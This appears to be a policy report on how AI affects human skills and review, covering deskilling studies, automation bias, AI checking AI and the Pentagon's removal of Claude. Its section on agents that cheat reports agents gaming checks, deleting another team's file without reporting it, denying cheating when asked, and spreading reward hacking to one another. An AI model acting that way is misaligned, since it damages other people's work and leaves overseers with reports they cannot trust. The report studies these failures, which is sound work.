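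Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they started using it. This smaller drop could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

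| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the trial could have missed a loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period, and the group had gained up to two years of general experience by then. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

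Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the harm may wear off once people go back to working without AI. Control room operators could not wait for their skills to return. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that doctors lose skills through AI in only one study, the Polish one.

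Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that some thinking skills had weakened, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, while other skills had stayed fairly intact.

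Other researchers found problems with hand-flying too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an approach flown by hand. Recent practice was a better predictor of their precision than total flying experience. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots perform five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their flying fell below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. The test could not show whether these pilots had once flown better.

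The studies of pilots support Bainbridge's view that skills need regular use, though each study is either small or compares different pilots rather than following the same ones over time. Officials and engineers do mostly mental work, so the thinking skills that weakened in the pilots Casner and colleagues studied are more relevant to them than manual skills.

### Learning a new skill with AI

Researchers can test learning more easily than the slow loss of old skills, because they can give AI to a random half of a group of beginners. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for the AI company Anthropic. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools none of them had used before. All could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then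 took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic's summary. (Shen and Tamkin give a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17.) AI did not make the programmers significantly faster on average. The largest difference in scores was in debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors during the tasks and the typical programmer with AI only one, so the AI group had less practice at fixing them.

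Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
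| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so the more curious programmers may have both asked better questions and learned more. The experiment lasted about an hour and did not test what the programmers remembered a month later. They also had no need to use Trio again, so they had less reason to learn it than they would in a job. On the other hand, the assistant was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that they used by chatting. An AI agent that does the whole task would leave them even less to practise.

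*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total. In one, participants solved fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5. The researchers then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for those who had not.

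Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. The researchers had dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could avoid being dropped by using AI. In a second experiment with 585 people, the researchers tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%.

Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The people who asked for answers had probably missed some practice or stopped trying, since ten minutes with a chatbot is too short to make anyone forget fractions. They faced no penalty for wrong answers, whereas an engineer in a blackout would have a much stronger reason to keep trying.

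Experiments in other fields point the same way:

- In a trial of secondary-school mathematics, pupils did better in practice with unrestricted AI but worse in a later test without it, as *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports. A version designed to act as a tutor largely avoided the harm.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, people used AI more when it cost them less to ask, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone.
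- Nearly 1,000 staff of the Boston Consulting Group took part in a trial on data science, and those with AI performed better across the tasks, according to *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on skill loss as an AI risk. Shen and Tamkin add that the consultants lost this advantage when they no longer had the AI.

The consulting trial is the closest to the work of government analysts. It suggests that AI let the consultants do work they had not learned to do. Their managers could not have known this from the finished work alone.

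Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, compared 10,419 competitive programmers' records on an open website, where nobody stops them using AI, with their entry to supervised contests that ban it. Two people can produce equally good work with AI even if only one has built up the skill. Yao's results fit the idea that contests with qualifying rounds admit the skilled one. An employer who wants to know how many staff could work without AI would have to test them without it.

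### Self-reports and brain activity

Many claims about AI and thinking rest on weaker evidence than these tests. Shen and Tamkin cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which office workers reported making less mental effort when they used AI. People often use tools to save effort, and the survey did not test whether the workers could still do the work alone. A study by Gerlich linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, but people who already found such thinking difficult may have used AI more often.

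People can also misjudge how AI affects them. In the experiment where AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, they believed it had made them 20% faster. Self-reports were more accurate in Shen and Tamkin's study, where the programmers who used AI felt they had learned less than the others did and also scored lower on the quiz.

Surveys are more useful for finding out why people don't practise. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that the airline's monitoring system will flag them. An organisation might discourage practice in a similar way if it counted every task done without AI as a lapse in productivity.

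Mitchell and colleagues cite a small, preliminary study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. This may only mean that the brain does less work while the AI writes. To show that people had lost a skill, researchers would need to test their writing after taking the AI away.

### Why the losses may be smaller than feared

People had similar worries about earlier tools. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies which found that calculators improved pupils' problem-solving. It also cites an analysis of over 400,000 older adults in which those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be partly because healthier people find technology easier to use. The paper argues that language models might be different because they can do the reasoning and writing, whereas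 a person using a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. It describes this as a hypothesis with limited support.

AI can also teach. A junior engineer can ask it a basic question at midnight, or a fifth explanation of the same point, without embarrassment. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, though the study covered only six doctors. The mathematics trial and the fraction experiment suggest that AI does less harm when it gives hints instead of answers.

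Some lost skills don't matter. Few engineers need to remember the exact commands of an old programming language if they can look them up, and practising them takes time from something more useful. New skills also replace old ones. In one scenario James Ancell wrote for the Government Analysis Function, analysts check everything AI produces before it reaches decision-makers, and good judgement counts for more in their careers than technical skill.

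However, people still need some way to develop judgement. An analyst who can tell that an unemployment figure looks wrong has probably spent years working with them. Current senior staff gained that experience before AI, so an office could run well on their judgement for a decade, but that wouldn't show that newcomers can develop it another way.

It is also hard to know in advance which skills will no longer be needed. A manager in the 1980s would have had good reason to stop teaching the slide-rule methods that Sleipner's engineers later fell back on.

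### Skills that a fallback needs

Of the skills that AI takes over, an organisation needs to preserve only those that staff could not relearn in time after a failure and those that let staff judge whether the AI is working properly. Without the second kind, staff may not know that they need a fallback.

| Job | Skills to keep | Skills that could probably lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a minister | Finding the evidence, seeing which option is missing, knowing whom to consult | Formatting, quick first drafts |
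| Deciding benefit claims | Weighing conflicting evidence and applying the law to an unusual case | Copying details between systems |
| Running a grid | Working out the state of the network from raw readings and deciding what to disconnect | Writing routine shift reports |
| Maintaining control software | Tracing why a pump has stopped and running it safely by hand | Remembering each manufacturer's commands |
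| Writing a safety case | Working out how one failure could cause another | Numbering and cross-referencing |

Most of the skills to keep involve diagnosis, which is where Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap. The skills that could lapse mostly involve producing a standard document or looking something up. But the two are hard to separate, because people often learn to diagnose problems while doing routine work.

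The number of people who need a skill depends on the job. A government department could get through a week-long AI outage with a few good drafters if it postponed less urgent papers, but a power grid needs enough trained operators to cover every shift.

### How junior officials and engineers learn

A new official writing two pages on hospital waiting times must find out which figures the department trusts, what the lawyers worry about and what the last minister rejected. A senior colleague then crosses out half of the draft and asks her how she knows the rest is true. After several years of this, she can review other people's drafts in the same way. Drafting trains her because colleagues correct her mistakes, though nobody designed it as training.

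If AI writes the first draft of a paper, a junior analyst may receive two clean pages and only have to correct a date. Her senior colleague gets a better paper sooner and has less reason to send it back. LSE's *Banking AI gains without hollowing workforce capabilities*, which draws partly on discussions with Bank of England staff, makes this point. AI does first drafts, simple code and data tidying most easily, and professionals have traditionally learned their trade by doing these tasks.

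A large share of junior work could change in this way. *All civil servants to get AI training* (Think Digital Partners, 2025) reports that the British government believed its most junior civil servants spent almost two-thirds of their time on routine tasks that could be automated. Much of that work, such as arranging meetings or filling in forms, probably teaches very little about policy, and officials would lose nothing by giving it up. The article also reports a plan to give all civil servants a working knowledge of AI, which would help them use it but not teach them to write a submission without it.

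Suppose officials used to write 30 submissions a year for five years, 150 in all, before they began approving other people's. If AI now drafts two-thirds of them, a new official writes 50 herself and corrects 100. She might learn as much if she questions each AI draft the way a senior colleague would have questioned hers. She might even learn more, because she has time to visit a hospital or sit in on meetings with the minister. But if she mostly approves what the AI wrote, she will reach the senior job with a third of the writing practice.

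Junior engineers face a similar change. With a tool like ABB's, AI draws the control diagrams and engineers check them. Graduates who only check diagrams don't get to learn from mistakes in their own, such as forgetting to allow for a stuck sensor and being corrected by a colleague. They still have to notice when the AI leaves out a safeguard.

Employers have a strong incentive to give AI to beginners first, even though beginners most need to practise. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites several experiments in which less experienced workers gained most from AI, including a productivity rise of roughly 30% or more among new customer-support staff.

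There is very little direct evidence about skill loss in the civil service. The experiments described here tested programmers, doctors, pilots, pupils, consultants and people recruited online. Britain's Copilot trial measured time saved, not what junior staff could do without it. Urban (2025), in *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future*, thinks the change could be good for policy officials if the civil service adapts quickly enough, but that is a judgement about the future.

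Any harm would also take years to appear. Officials who joined in 2025 may not be clearing advice to ministers until the 2030s, and until then people who learned to draft without AI will catch many of the mistakes. A department could detect any harm sooner by asking some second-year officials to write a submission without AI and comparing the results with submissions second-year officials wrote in 2022.

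## Why human review misses errors

Japanese officials check the parliamentary answers that Gennai drafts, an expert read Gordian's 208 pages, and engineers approve AI-written control programs before installing them. These checks get weaker as reviewers lose expertise, but even reviewers who keep their skills can miss many errors.

Human review sometimes catches errors. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved with AI in British public services between June and August 2025. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary "called out something completely different". If she had not read it, the interviewee said, the client might not have received the right care plan. The story is second-hand, and interviews like these can reveal only the errors that someone noticed.

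### How better AI can lead to more failures

A simple formula gives the number of errors that get past a reviewer:

missed errors = N × e × (1 − c)

N is the number of items, e is the share that contain an error, and c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office reviews 100 AI drafts a week, 5% contain an error and the reviewer catches 80% of them:

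100 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.8) = 1

The office then buys a better AI that makes errors in only 1% of drafts, and uses it to produce 1,000 drafts a week. The reviewer has less time for each one and now catches only 40% of the errors:

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.4) = 6

The rate of missed errors has fallen from 1% of drafts to 0.6%, but the number of drafts has risen from 100 a week to 1,000, so six errors now get through each week instead of one. To get back to one, the reviewer would have to catch 90% of the errors.

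The error rate matters most to a person whose appeal is being decided. It is also the fairer measure if the office had to decide all 1,000 cases anyway, because at the old rate it would have got ten wrong. The total number of errors matters more if somebody has to repair each one, or if a single error could harm everyone. A tribunal that can rehear two cases a week could rehear one wrongly decided case but not six. If each draft changed the settings of the same power grid, and any missed error could cause a blackout, the chance of at least one missed error in a week would rise from 63% to 99.8%, assuming errors are independent.

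The time a reviewer needs also grows quickly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects. If an error takes m minutes to find on average, a reviewer who spends t minutes on a draft catches this share of errors:

c = 1 − exp(−t/m)

If m is 5 minutes, catching 80% of the errors in a draft takes about 8 minutes, and catching 40% takes about 2.5. The invented reviewer used to spend 13 hours a week on 100 drafts and catch 80% of the errors. She now spends 43 hours a week on 1,000 drafts and catches 40%. Catching 80% again would take 134 hours a week, and catching 90% would take 192, the work of nearly five full-time reviewers.

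Reviewers can reasonably check a better AI less. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to a missed error spends less time on a more accurate AI, and lets errors through at the same rate as before. Better AI then makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the AI is so good that checking isn't worth the time. If a missed error takes 600 minutes to deal with and one caught in time takes 10 minutes to fix, checking stops being worthwhile at an error rate of about 0.85%. But to show with 95% confidence that an AI had reached that rate, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. These results depend on simple assumptions, such as that a draft contains at most one important error.

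Staff may not be able to use the time AI saves them to check its work. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, raises the possibility that rising expectations take up the time saved. Some checks also take almost as long as the original work. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of public defenders, notes that a case that once had one dashboard-camera video may now have twelve streams of footage. To verify an AI's account of the footage, a lawyer would have to watch the hours of video that the AI was meant to spare them.

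### Why reviewers approve too much

A hypothetical reviewer used to find one error in every 25 drafts and now finds one in every 250. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Adding reviewers may not help much. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of how people classify images of blood cells, warns that people who rarely see a positive case can all make the same mistakes.

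The reviewer's own record also makes the AI look more accurate than it is, because she finds errors in 0.4% of drafts when 1% contain them. If she becomes less careful, she will find even fewer, and the AI will appear to have improved.

Well-written text gives a reviewer little warning of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial AI products that write doctors' notes. Two of them recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place, because the consultations were by telephone. Such a note can look normal to anyone who doesn't know the consultation was by phone. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes automation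 bias worse.

An AI's explanations can make people rely on it too much. But research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task without AI. A link to the exact paragraph of a law is therefore likely to help a reviewer more than a persuasive argument about what the law means.

Reviewers also have to consider blame. Suppose an engineer holds up a safety document for two days to trace a number that turns out to be right. Her manager knows she caused the delay. If she approves the document and the number is wrong, the mistake may not surface for years, and by then she shares the blame with the author, the AI supplier and everyone else who signed. Lyu and colleagues report some related evidence from services for children with special educational needs, where interviewees described a "liability mismatch"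 in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI were not those with the authority or ability to act.

Professional liability can, however, encourage careful checking, because a doctor who signs a false note may be held responsible for it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, half of the 141 who used AI note-takers were slightly concerned about the legal risks. Still, while about 41% of these users corrected nearly all the AI's documentation, 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. The survey cannot show whether the second group had better tools or missed more errors.

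### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong. In one experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like their ordinary work but that a language model handled badly. According to Lijo, consultants who had the model finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had no consequences for them.

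Experience only partly protects reviewers from missing errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
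|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy item, cadets had a predicted 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. Harder items would probably have misled more people, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

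Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort.

There is less evidence about officials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who received a computer-generated risk assessment of each defendant. The judges adjusted to its recommendations at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. Officials can therefore learn to ignore a tool as well as to follow it, although a risk assessment is easier to disregard than a finished draft.

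Some of the research exaggerates the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used people recruited online, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence or none. The radiologists in Dratsch's study are an exception, but 30% of the later suggestions they saw were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would accept from a real product. Officials who review AI drafts know their subject, as the experts did, but after 200 drafts in a week they may have as much reason to hurry as the online workers.

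Review can also be very effective. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, equivalent to a catch rate of about 88%. Errors were so common that the reviewers had no reason to assume a note was correct.

### Agents that cheat

The formula for missed errors works best for innocent mistakes, which are no more likely to occur where the reviewer isn't looking. An AI agent may instead take a shortcut that satisfies the check without doing the job. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 computer environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents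 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan's site and a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), give these results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
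| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A reviewer who checked only how much space was free would have approved the work.

Suppose agents do the invented office's 1,000 weekly jobs and cheat in eight of them (0.8%), and the reviewer catches only two of the eight because the rest look like finished work. The other six get through, doubling the total number of missed failures to 12. The rate in a real office could be much lower, since many jobs offer no tempting shortcut, or much higher with the worst models in the table. The choice of version matters as well as the supplier, because Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

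Asking the agent what it did may not help a reviewer find errors. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most would not admit it when asked. The institute uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intention to deceive, but with or without that intention, the work looks complete to a reviewer.

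Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. When it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When it showed that an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A reviewer who finds one cheat therefore has good reason to check nearby agents' work, and rejecting that cheat may not stop the others.

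### Using AI to check AI

AI can read every item without getting tired, so it could make up for much of the attention that a reviewer loses. Suppose a second model checks the work containing the six ordinary errors that the hypothetical reviewer misses each week. If it catches 70% of them, 1.8 remain on average. If it shares the first model's blind spots and cannot detect half of the errors, it catches 70% of the other three, and 3.9 remain.

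Fox and colleagues found that AI judges detect omissions in medical notes less reliably than additions or alterations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and had the judges score both against the transcript of the consultation. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note could be identified from the scores 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote did not solve the problem.

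The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with errors and 6.2% of the perfect ones. It still missed most of the notes with errors, but it replaced a vague question about whether anything was missing with specific questions about whether the note included each fact. A department could check a ministerial briefing the same way, by listing the options in the source papers and looking for each in the draft, but this would not find an option that appears in none of the papers.

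People may be better than models at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, although *For the record* describes omissions as difficult for human reviewers too. If people and models miss different things, using both should catch more errors than using either alone.

AI reviewers can also check less when told to expect few errors. Lijo had a model check briefs containing nine figures each against company filings. When he told it that the drafting AI made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When it was given the true error rate, it let none through.

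In government, AI can also help choose which cases people examine. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food-aid programme. If AI flags 60% of the errors it can detect, and staff review only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raises this to 25. Even if AI flags every error it can detect, the numbers are 21 without ordinary review and 27 with it, because AI cannot detect some kinds of error. These results come from a model with assumed error rates, but they show why reviewing only what the AI flags can save staff time yet miss too many errors.

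Computer-checked proofs avoid most of these problems where they apply. An AI writes a proof in a formal language, and a separate program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, so fluent writing makes no difference. A person no longer has to read thousands of steps, but still has to check that the theorem says what was intended. This works well in mathematics and for some properties of software. It could not have caught the error in the gripper that never opened, because the rules for that program contained the same misunderstanding as the code. It also cannot check whether a minister has seen the best options, because nobody can state that as a theorem.

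### The scrutable state

AI might also help outsiders check the government. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that American government has faced the same dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Agencies need expertise to deal with complex problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand. During one technical case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

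Courts have mostly checked whether an agency kept a record and gave plausible reasons, instead of whether it was right. These requirements have grown, and changing one number in the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

Caputo wants a "scrutable" state, which outsiders can understand without forcing agencies to become simple. AI could translate technical material, identify the assumptions on which a decision depends, and let judges or citizens question a huge record cheaply. He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI themselves:

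- They would keep a dossier on each system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- They would have to follow a new legal procedure if an update to the AI in effect changed the rule it applies.
- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI to set standards.

The last idea directly addresses the problem of volume. One audit of a system can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. But a court that confirms only that an audit took place would again be checking procedure instead of substance. Caputo thinks agencies could build the basic arrangement with current technology, given testing and safeguards. He considers it more speculative that AI could eventually let courts verify an agency's reasoning itself.

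A court that used the same model as the agency could miss the same errors. Lawsuits offer some protection, because each side has a reason to look for the other's errors and can choose a different model. A parliamentary committee that relied on one model for everything would lack that protection.

Access to documents may matter more than the ability to read them. The cabinet paper on Robodebt left out income averaging, so an AI given only that paper could not have found the legal problem. An AI that also had the government lawyers' advice could have pointed it out in seconds.

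## What happened when the Pentagon had to give up Anthropic's AI

Governments rarely have to give up an AI system their staff rely on, so most plans for doing so are untested. The US military had to in 2026, when President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it on the eve of war with Iran to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model onto the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Until early 2026, Claude was the only language model publicly known to run there. Staff used it to turn masses of raw data into readable intelligence. It also ran inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that supplies intelligence analysis and helps target weapons. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that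 the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, and that Claude had no connection to weapons.

### The dispute

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court record, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

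The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command should decide how the armed forces use a tool. In a statement quoted by O'Brien and Toropin (2026) in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, it said it would not let a vendor put troops at risk by restricting "the lawful use of a critical capability". A senior official also raised practical objections in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), arguing that the two forbidden areas were not clearly defined, that the Pentagon could not negotiate with a company over individual uses, and that Claude might unexpectedly block a particular use.

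Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Amodei added that the limits covered broad areas of use and gave the company no say in operations. A standard of "lawful" use may also permit more surveillance than it seems to. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) notes that surveillance law does not account for AI, and that the Pentagon can already collect Americans' social media posts and concealed-carry permits. AI could make it far easier to search and combine such records.

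The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, though it could have ended the contract and bought another model instead. Federal rules define such a risk in terms of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. A group of former officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, told Congress that applying the label to an American company that had declined to remove safeguards was a "category error".

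Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation, along with Trump's government-wide ban. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

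Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon may not return to Claude, since it could still prefer other suppliers.

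### From the order to the last use

On 27 February, Trump banned the whole federal government from using Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The same day, Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

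Within hours of Hegseth's first announcement, OpenAI had announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks, but the deal alone did not give users a working replacement. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then being used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

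Many users did not want to stop using Claude. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

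Different parts of the military moved at different speeds. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) reported that the Air Force's research laboratory had told contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

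On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that all the work in Maven had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The BBC's report came 33 days after the 180-day deadline and a little over seven months after Hegseth's first announcement.

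Michael's account is hard to reconcile with what several sources told the BBC. They said the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026). The accounts could both be true if that work ran outside Maven and was part of the last 10%. Michael did not say whether his 90% figure referred to systems, users or tasks. If the easy systems moved first, the last 10% may have taken a large share of the effort.

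### What had to change besides the model

People who had worked on such systems gave very different estimates of how long the switch would take, partly because they were describing different tasks.

| Part of the switch | The work involved | What people said about time |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Installing another one on the network | Minutes, according to Scientific American |
| Certification | Reviewing and approving the new system for military networks | Months, or 12 to 18 months, according to two contractors quoted by Air Force Times |
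| Connections and prompts | Rebuilding the software and instructions written for Claude | Finished in Maven "months" before September, according to Michael |
| People | Learning what the new model does well and badly | No estimate in figures |

The estimate of 12 to 18 months came from Joe Saunders, the head of the contractor RunSafe Security, and applied to replacing an existing system with a new one. The Pentagon was much faster. This may be because a new model inside an approved platform needs less review than a whole new system, or because officials hurried the reviews. None of the reports describes the checks on the replacements. If officials cut them short, security problems or unreliable output may appear later.

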